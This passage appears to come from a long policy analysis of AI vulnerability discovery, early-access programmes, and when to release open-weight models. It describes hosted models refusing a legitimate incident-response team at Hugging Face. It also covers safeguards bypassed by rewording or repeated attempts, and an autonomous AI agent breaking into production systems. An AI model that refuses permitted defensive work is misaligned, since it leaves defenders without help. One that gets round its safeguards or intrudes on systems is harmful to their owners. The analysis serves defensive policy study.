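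Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting solution than speeding up patches. They suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that make whole classes of exploit fail. Preventing a flaw avoids patch lag, but rewriting old software takes money and time, even with AI to help, and someone still has to install the new version.

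### From exploit to break-in

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find machines that run the vulnerable software, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. As Lambert noted, a Firefox exploit only works if people visit a page that carries it, and the Windows exploits only work if the attacker has already got in another way, such as with a stolen password. A ransomware gang inside a company then usually has to find the important systems and take control of them. Mandiant reports that these gangs now routinely target the backups too.

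These steps are one reason most exploits never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025, but attackers used only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities. Much of the AI-generated exploit code in that count was broken or fake, so the gap overstates how often working exploits go unused. Mandiant's 2023 analysis, from before AI-written exploits were common, found no known attacks on 72% of the vulnerabilities that had at least one public exploit or demonstration.

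Two flaws from that analysis suggest that attackers move faster when a flaw is easy to exploit reliably. Once an exploit was available for a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin, attackers quickly began using it, and they could run it automatically against many sites. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access equipment also got immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because it was difficult to make an exploit work reliably against the equipment's protections. A model that can do that work removes much of the delay in cases like Fortinet's. It does not make an unattractive target worth attacking unless it also makes the rest of the attack easier.

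The later stages of an attack have been getting quicker without much help from AI. In 2022, when one criminal group broke into a network and passed the access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Someone who can get exploits from a downloaded model may not need to learn these later stages, since criminal partners already specialise in them.

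## Whether early access produces installed fixes in time

Early access to a model protects people only if fixes reach their machines before attackers get a comparable model. An early-access programme can find a record number of flaws and still leave most machines as exposed as before if the fixes aren't installed.

### How long developers have waited

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long several developers waited between announcing a model and publishing its weights. The longest wait was for GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version OpenAI published 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Chinese developers waited much less in 2026. The worry about GPT-2 was misleading text, which defenders could not have stopped by patching software during the wait.

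| Model | Wait before weights | Access during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days | Smaller versions, published in stages |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 11 days | Hosted, open to the public |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 11 days, announced as two weeks | Hosted, with sensitive exploit features for vetted partners only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 12 days | Hosted |

Moonshot's two delays gave defenders no real head start, because attackers could use the same hosted service from the first day if they accepted the risk of being logged. Z.ai did reserve something for its partners. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the ledger came out on launch day, so Z.ai's models had found those flaws before the wait began.

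The weights came out on August 25, three days earlier than promised, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That gave Z.ai's partners eleven days of early access. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Even a flaw that a partner reported on the first morning would therefore typically have had no fix when the weights appeared, let alone an installed one.

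### What Project Glasswing fixed

Glasswing had longer. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and 140 days passed before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

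Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest case of early access leading to fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high-severity. Because Firefox updates itself, most users probably had the fixes soon after the release.

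The evidence for the other partners is indirect. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own batches of patches to keep growing for some time. Anthropic's report does not give the number of fixes for the 10,000 flaws, but the company says it will publish much more detail once patches are widely deployed.

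More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and keeps a public dashboard. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The November figures for vulnerabilities reported and patched come from Anthropic (2026), and the other November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

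| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by people | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That count came ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, so the head start itself produced fewer known fixes. According to eWeek, Anthropic also cautioned that a patch in the original project does not mean downstream users have installed it.

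In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to maintainers still being early in their 90 days. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about three-fifths of those reports had no known fix more than five months later. Some of those reports will have been duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the real record is somewhat better. But between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

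In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much smaller figure. It compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, which its author, Patrick Garrity, called "a staggering failure". The comparison is too harsh, because nobody had yet checked most of those findings or told a maintainer about them. The 217 also comes from a separate ledger of individual flaws, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Garrity himself found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic in public records.

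The public totals are 217, 442 and 629, so outsiders can't say exactly how many flaws the programme has removed. Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

Garrity's figures on duplicates may matter more than the dispute over fixes. The ledger listed two findings as duplicates on September 8 and more than 1,600 by November 2. Garrity thinks other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sit unread. A jump that sudden probably also reflects a batch of relabelling. But if even a few hundred of the duplicates are genuine rediscoveries, attackers can find the same flaws, and the defenders' advantage shrinks the longer the reports go unread.

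Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That share, about 0.5%, is not far from the 1% or so of all vulnerabilities that attackers ever use. It suggests that a typical Glasswing fix, like most fixes, prevents little harm by itself. But it can't show what attackers would have done with flaws that are still secret or that maintainers patched in time.

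### Too many reports for the maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had more time to design patches. They were also dealing with a large number of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

Pesoli and colleagues explain the problem by separating the cost of a finished fix into stages: generating a candidate, checking it, working out how serious it is, preparing a patch, and reviewing and shipping it. Suppose a model produces 100 candidates at $10 each, and 90 are real. An engineer paid $100 an hour spends two hours checking each candidate and six hours on the patch for each real flaw. The total is

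$1,000 + $20,000 + $54,000 = $75,000

or about $833 per fix. The model accounts for $11 of that. Making it free would cut the cost of a fix by just over 1%, while halving the engineer's time would cut it by almost half. (The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.) A better model helps if it also checks its own findings and writes patches that a maintainer can trust.

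Patching speed also depends heavily on who owns the code. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company fixing its own code may achieve more with an ordinary hosted model and a few engineers than with privileged access to the best model.

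Anthropic also ran short of reviewers. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) announced free, regular scans of projects by the company's strongest models. Projects that join the service, OSS Scanner, receive reports that no person has reviewed (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026).

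This gets reports out faster by leaving maintainers to check them. Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are discouraging. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. They therefore confirmed 24% of the reports they assessed, while outside reviewers confirmed 94% in Anthropic's main programme. Experts had examined curl closely for years, so a neglected project might get more useful reports, but it would probably have fewer people to read them.

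Maintainers will soon have less time as well. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's reason is that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) gives further terms:

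- After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, instead of 45.
- It will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.
- Maintainers who have already missed the 90-day deadline for a serious flaw get another 30 days. From January 1, Anthropic will publish the reports that remain unfixed.

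If rediscovery is common, the theory of disclosure supports a shorter deadline. But a deadline works by making a vendor reassign engineers to the problem, and a volunteer project may have no one to reassign. Publishing a backlog of unfixed flaws in January could also create the kind of busy period in which attackers have succeeded before. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* reduces the risk somewhat by committing the company to try to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project a large batch of reports, and to include a candidate patch when it has one.

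### Daybreak and Gold Eagle

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives vetted defenders access to cyber models before the public, both directly and through security vendors. The vendors could help organisations that Glasswing doesn't reach, because one vendor can look for flaws and arrange updates for thousands of customers that have no security staff. But wider access doesn't show that more flaws get fixed. A fair comparison with Glasswing would need counts of the flaws that Daybreak's users found and fixed, and of the fixes they deployed.

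The US government has tried to deal with the flow of reports instead. On July 14, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house run with private companies. It is meant to receive reports of flaws found with AI, verify and rank them, and pass them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. In principle, this could save maintainers a lot of work, since eleven people who find the same flaw would generate one verified report. Commey points out that the announcement says intake and ranking have begun but gives no repair times or evidence of reduced harm.

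Anthropic has broadened its early access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals into three tiers of access. It also enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems, where patching is slowest. Those defenders may benefit more from help isolating or monitoring old equipment than from a longer list of its flaws.

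### A game about release timing

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long defenders' head start should last. They use a game in which a lab first chooses how many weeks defenders get a new model before everyone else. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more flaws, each taking one action a week.

The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also reverse-engineer it. The chance that each attempt succeeds depends on the model. For Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of success is 31% for detecting a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping always succeeds and takes one week.

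A step with a 31% chance each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw shows what each way of releasing the model does to the race:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

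When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from about 1.5 to 3.1 weeks because the attacker has fewer steps and the model improves exploit writing the most. When only the defender gets it, the patch comes out before the exploit.

Machines remain vulnerable until the patch is installed. In each week of the game that the attacker uses a working exploit, the loss is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched. Landolt and colleagues based the installation speed on the 63-day mean repair time for the software sector in Edgescan's 2025 report. That is nine weekly rounds, so one-ninth of the machines get the patch each week and all of them have it after nine weeks.

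The lab weighs these losses against a penalty for each week of delay. With one flaw, it does best by giving the defender 12 weeks of early access. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks, because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. The 24-week window cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the model to everyone at the same time.

The general argument that equal access favours attackers when they have a shorter path is persuasive. The numbers of days deserve much less trust, because nobody measured the weekly chances of success behind them. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who estimated the chances from published test results. Five roles played by one model can easily share its mistakes. When the team redrew the estimates at random within the panel's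 range of disagreement, early access remained the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of cases, but that test can't catch an error common to all five.

At least one of the game's estimates seems to make attackers far too slow. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about three and a half weeks on average to turn a shipped patch into an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced exploits from patches within about 12 hours for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws. Correcting the estimate may not change the game's result much, because the result depends only weakly on it. The result depends most on how quickly defenders write and test patches, which was also the bottleneck in Glasswing.

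Another assumption is that a week's delay is as bad for the lab as a week of attacks on 5% of the machines. The 5% figure was chosen from the range that gives a window between zero and the maximum. A lab that considered delay worse than this would choose a shorter window.

The game uses 63 days, an average repair time, as the time by which every machine is patched. If machines install a patch at a steady rate over that period, their average wait is only about 32 days, not 63. The game also leaves out devices that never get a fix. Slower patching would increase the damage from an early attack, but each week of delaying release would also protect fewer machines, so it is hard to guess whether a more realistic patching curve would lengthen or shorten the best window.

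### The odds that a head start works

The attacker in that game can't get the new model, or one like it, until the lab allows it. Commey drops this assumption. Selected defenders get the model on day 0, and their head start succeeds if they deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. The probability is

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the daily rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the daily rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in days. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never closes. The second part is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the window closes. Both rates are constant, as in the simple patching curve.

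Suppose the median installation time is 43 days, as in Verizon's data. Then μ is ln 2/43, or about 0.0161 a day. Suppose also that attackers need 198 days on average to obtain a substitute, which makes λ about 0.0051. That is toward the upper end of the four to seven months by which AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found open models trailing closed ones on cyber tasks. For a 14-day window the probability is

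0.761 × (1 − e^(−0.296)) = 0.195

or about 20%. The table adds longer windows, and attackers who need only 60 days.

| Window | Attackers need 198 days | Attackers need 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20% | 18% |
| 90 days | 65% | 47% |
| 168 days | 74% | 49% |
| No end | 76% | 49% |

With a two-week early-access window, the attackers' speed hardly matters, because most defenders haven't finished installing fixes when the window closes. If attackers are slow, extending it to 90 days more than triples the chance that fixes are installed in time. Extending it further helps little, because the remaining risk is that attackers find another route. In Commey's extreme example, with slow defenders and fast attackers, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless one does no better.

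The percentages are optimistic, mainly because the calculation starts with a fix ready to install. If defenders first need two weeks to find and confirm a flaw, and the maintainers need another two to patch it, a 14-day window cannot succeed. If attackers need 198 days, this four-week delay lowers the probability of success from 65% to 48% for a 90-day window and from 74% to 63% for a 168-day window. Most of the open-source flaws in Glasswing either took far longer than two weeks to patch or had not been patched.

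The 43-day figure could be too low, because organisations patch less urgently when no attacker is known to be using a flaw, or too high, because a typical machine gets the fix before a company's last one does. Commey's formula describes one representative deployment, so the 65% is not the share of the world's machines that would be safe.

The 198-day figure is even less certain. AISI compared the release dates of models that perform about equally well, not how long a particular attacker would take to obtain one. Commey warns against treating the lag between releases as the time needed to acquire a model. A government might steal a closed model's weights, and a criminal might buy access to the hosted version through an intermediary, without waiting for an open model. Other attackers would take longer than the lag suggests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so many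 small gangs could download the weights but be unable to use them.

A constant rate is also unrealistic because one release can give nearly all attackers a substitute at once, rather than one by one. A head start that has looked safe for months can therefore end in a day. Before GLM-5.3 became available on August 25, most attackers had no freely available model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and afterwards anyone with enough hardware could run one.

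### Fixed dates or patching milestones

Commey recommends tying the release of weights to what defenders have achieved. Milestones could include tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source components, and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise deploy a fix. A developer would then publish the weights when enough of this work was done, however many days that took.

The main attraction of a milestone is that it measures protection directly, whereas the 11 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out would have passed whether or not anyone patched anything. Unlike a fixed date, a milestone would also reward the developer for helping, because funding maintainers or supplying good patches would bring the release forward.

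Milestones are much harder to define. A rule that maintainers must fix half of all findings might never be met, because the model keeps finding more. In Glasswing, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in the eight weeks to November 2. The rule would have to use a fixed list, such as the serious flaws confirmed by a certain day. It also could not require every machine to have the fix, since some never will. Somebody other than the developer would have to do the counting. Internet scans can show which public servers still run an old version, and browser makers can see which versions people use, but neither method can show whether a hospital scanner on an internal network has the fix.

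The choice of milestone would also give some people power over the release. A developer eager to publish would prefer an easy target, such as the number of patches written. Competitors that sell hosted access might argue for one that nobody can meet. A slow vendor could delay the release by doing nothing, and would feel less pressure to act than it does under a deadline.

A milestone with a deadline avoids the worst of these problems. For example, a developer could list 500 serious flaws on March 1 and publish the weights once 80% of the affected internet-facing machines had the fixes, or on September 1 at the latest. The deadline keeps pressure on vendors and limits how long defenders without hosted access have to wait. Commey would also reopen the decision if someone else published comparable weights or if the promised protections failed to appear. If a rival published similar weights in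 May, waiting until September would no longer keep the capability from attackers who could run the rival's model. If vendors had fixed only a tenth of the flaws by August, the developer would have to decide whether more time would help or the work had stopped for lack of people.

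## Whether attackers already have substitutes

Delaying a release doesn't protect anyone from attackers who already have an equally useful model, so the benefit of a delay depends on what attackers would use instead. Much of the disagreement about this comes from comparing the new model with different baselines.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a way of assessing marginal risk from computer security:

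1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to anything new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against these steps. Their findings could still be right, but none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

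Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities, and they judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

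They also warned against treating all cyber threats as a single threat. Writing exploits needs its own analysis. One example is a criminal gang that can rent a few powerful servers and wants to turn newly published fixes into attacks.

Criminals can already use public exploits for older flaws on unpatched machines. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days while years-old flaws still let them in. If organisations patched the old flaws, criminals would have more reason to use a model to develop new exploits.

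The evidence for step four is much stronger than it was in 2024, because Ament and colleagues have since used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. This shows that a gang could do the same, but not that any has. Potential victims can respond by installing fixes sooner, but the companies in Verizon's data fully fixed a smaller share of exploited flaws in 2025 than the year before, so the assumption that defenders would invest enough looks doubtful. For a gang that needs fresh exploits, the marginal risk is probably no longer low.

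Even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

### Compared with what?

Bommasani, Kapoor and others had earlier suggested measuring marginal risk against either closed models or pre-existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). By 2026 the pre-existing technologies included other open models, and the two comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions.

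People who expect little harm from a release usually compare it with open models that attackers can already download. Uren, for example, wrote in June that progress in open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. People who want restrictions compare it with hosted models, whose providers refuse some requests, keep logs and ban customers. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, partly because the simple techniques that got past its safeguards failed against Claude.

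Scores on ExploitBench, a public test covering 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, show how much the choice matters. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, much as an attacker working from a public fix would. It earns credit for each of 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any program. A model that scores 50% has earned half of the available credit, but has not necessarily produced a complete exploit for half of the flaws.

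CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, while Z.ai reported 24.4% for its own GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two sources' figures are roughly comparable, since CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was therefore far ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, but no better than Mythos Preview, a hosted model from April. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

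Comparing a new model with earlier open models therefore favours whoever publishes second. By this comparison, GLM-5.3 looked like a big increase in risk in August, but an equally capable model released by another company in October would have seemed to add almost none.

Attackers can also misuse hosted models, which complicates the comparison with them. The man in Addis Ababa did so for more than 1,000 sessions, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. The wording of a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which describe the same kind of work without a malicious purpose.

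Suppose a provider blocks nine in ten attempts to write an exploit. If each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who tries ten times gets through with probability

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

An attacker may not find ten attempts worthwhile if the provider closes the account after each block and every new account takes an hour and a stolen credit card. Bans and identity checks can therefore matter as much as refusals.

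Neither baseline fits every attacker. Without the released weights, an intelligence service might use its own tools or a stolen model, a gang might use an older open model or a hosted one under false names, and a novice might have nothing that works. A useful estimate of marginal risk has to treat these attackers separately.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is a reasonable place to start when considering attackers who would otherwise wait for the next open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag in July 2026 using two kinds of test.

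AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Some needed only a technical background, and the hardest needed a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

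The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The simulated networks also have no staff to notice an intrusion and respond, so they are easier targets than a well-defended company.

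CAISI combined several cyber benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty, and placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Who measured it | Open model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
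| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmarks | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined index | 6–7 months |

The tests and the models both changed between July and October, so the results don't show that open models fell further behind. AISI's measurements suggest the lag shrank, since it had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the lag in general ability is even shorter, averaging four months since January 2026.

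The lag also varies by skill. GLM-5.3's estimated overall lag was six to seven months, but on ExploitBench the model nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was less than five months older. Z.ai's extra training seems to have brought its model closer to the frontier in exploit-writing than in cyber skills overall. Fasano and colleagues report that in its September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

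GLM-5.3 is weaker at complete attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it finished three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A gang that already knows how to move through a network could use GLM-5.3 just for the exploits, but a beginner would need it to do the rest as well.

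Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because a developer can train its model on similar problems. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. ExploitBench is public, so some of GLM-5.3's gain could come from such training, though such training can't explain its success against current versions of Firefox.

Testing closed models without their separate filters makes them look more useful to attackers than they are. CAISI switched the filters off when it measured the models' skills because it wanted to know the most they could do. It did the same in July for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Customers, including attackers, get these models with the filters on.

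Price matters too. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices for online access, so they don't include the cost of buying or renting machines to run a private copy.

None of these lags predicts the next one. AISI warned in July that open models might not reproduce the jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but within weeks GLM-5.3 largely reproduced it for exploit-writing. Closed models have since improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, on every completed run, broke into a better-protected simulated network that had no deliberately planted way in. Attackers may not yet have a downloadable substitute for what these models can do with their safeguards off.

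### Who gets delayed

Restricting an AI model delays everyone who can't get it elsewhere, including defenders. Commey, whose formula for the chance of a successful head start appeared earlier, also built a wider model that weighs the effects on three groups. Able attackers can steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The third group is the many defenders without special access.

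Let λ_S be the yearly rate at which able attackers obtain a substitute while the developer restricts its model, and let λ_D be the same rate for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so in Commey's main example, where λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, able attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Restriction delays defenders more than able attackers whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D. This could easily happen when the defender is a hospital that may use only approved suppliers and the attacker is a gang with no such restriction.

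Publishing immediately adds less to a group that would soon have had a substitute anyway. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, the expected gain after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

With Commey's values of q, 1.10 for able attackers and 0.95 for defenders, defenders gain slightly more after one year (0.47) than able attackers do (0.43), even though the model is more useful to the attackers. But an opportunist with no substitute for the model has a λ near zero and gains almost the full q. If q is 1 for this group, each opportunist gains more than twice as much as an able attacker or a defender.

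Commey then asks how fast able attackers must be for publication to do more good than harm. Let K be the total harm they would do if they had the model from today, with future harm discounted at a rate ρ per year. Since they would eventually find a substitute, publishing adds only part of K. Let B be the net value of everything else that publishing changes: the gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from opportunists and a one-time cost for copies that nobody can recall. In the simplest version of the model, publishing is better when

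B > K × ρ / (ρ + λ_S)

and, if B is positive, this means that λ_S must exceed ρ(K/B − 1).

This example uses Commey's ρ of 0.35 and assumes that K is 100. If the gains are worth 50 and opportunists do 30 of harm, B is 20 and the threshold is 1.4 a year, so publishing is better if able attackers would otherwise find a substitute within 8.6 months on average. If opportunists do 40 of harm, B falls to 10 and that average must be less than 3.8 months. If they do 50 or more, publishing is worse however quickly able attackers would find a substitute.

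The measured lags of four to seven months lie between those two thresholds. They are only a rough guide to how long an attacker needs. Even if they were exact, the answer would still depend on how much harm opportunists do, which nobody has measured.

Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which of four policies performed best. A second run used wider input ranges.

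| Policy | Best in main run | Best in wider run |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish now, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of combinations that Commey chose for illustration, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. Widening the ranges alone moved restricted access from a distant third to nearly tied for first.

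Within the main run, restriction won 25.3% of the time where able attackers found substitutes slowest and 12.9% where they found them fastest. It won 2.5% of the time where opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. In this model, the number of new, less skilled attackers therefore matters more than what China or a major ransomware gang could already do, which gets a lot of attention in debates about open weights.

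In the main run, default safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse, although able attackers remove them at once. This range assumes that opportunists cannot download a copy of the model from which someone else has already removed the refusals. If they can, the true figure could be below 30%.

The discount rate is also questionable. Commey's model discounts future harm at 35% a year, so harm next year counts for much less than harm today, which makes delay valuable. If able attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, publishing immediately adds 27% of K. With a discount rate of 5%, it would add only 5% of K. Commey used the same discount rate in every run, so the table does not reflect this uncertainty.

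### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of restrictions delaying a defender comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. The response team had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI agents to work out what had happened and which passwords and keys were at risk.

The hosted models blocked the team's requests. Commey attributes this to the real attack commands and exploit code in the requests, which the safeguards treated as part of an attack. Hugging Face did not name the providers. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the evidence from outside companies.

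Hugging Face needed a model that would work on exploits without refusing, the same quality that worries CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks.

This single case shows that hosted safeguards can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency, when a delay of hours may matter, but not how often that happens. Nobody ran a matched comparison, so we don't know how much time GLM-5.2 saved, or whether a provider would have lifted the block if Hugging Face had asked. The case is also weak evidence about what gives attackers their advantage, because OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

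The case supports having some capable open model available. It is weaker support for publishing each new one, because GLM-5.2 was already a month old and good enough for the job. People who demand a marginal analysis of the risks should also accept a marginal analysis of the benefits, and ask what a response team could do with the next release that it could not do with GLM-5.2.

There are also ways to help such a team without publishing anything. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run privately when the hosted ones refuse. Commey adds that this model need not be public, and that a provider could offer approved responders an emergency mode that logs every action. Both options would suit a large operator that plans ahead, but a small company is unlikely to have arranged either before a break-in.

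### When small steps add up

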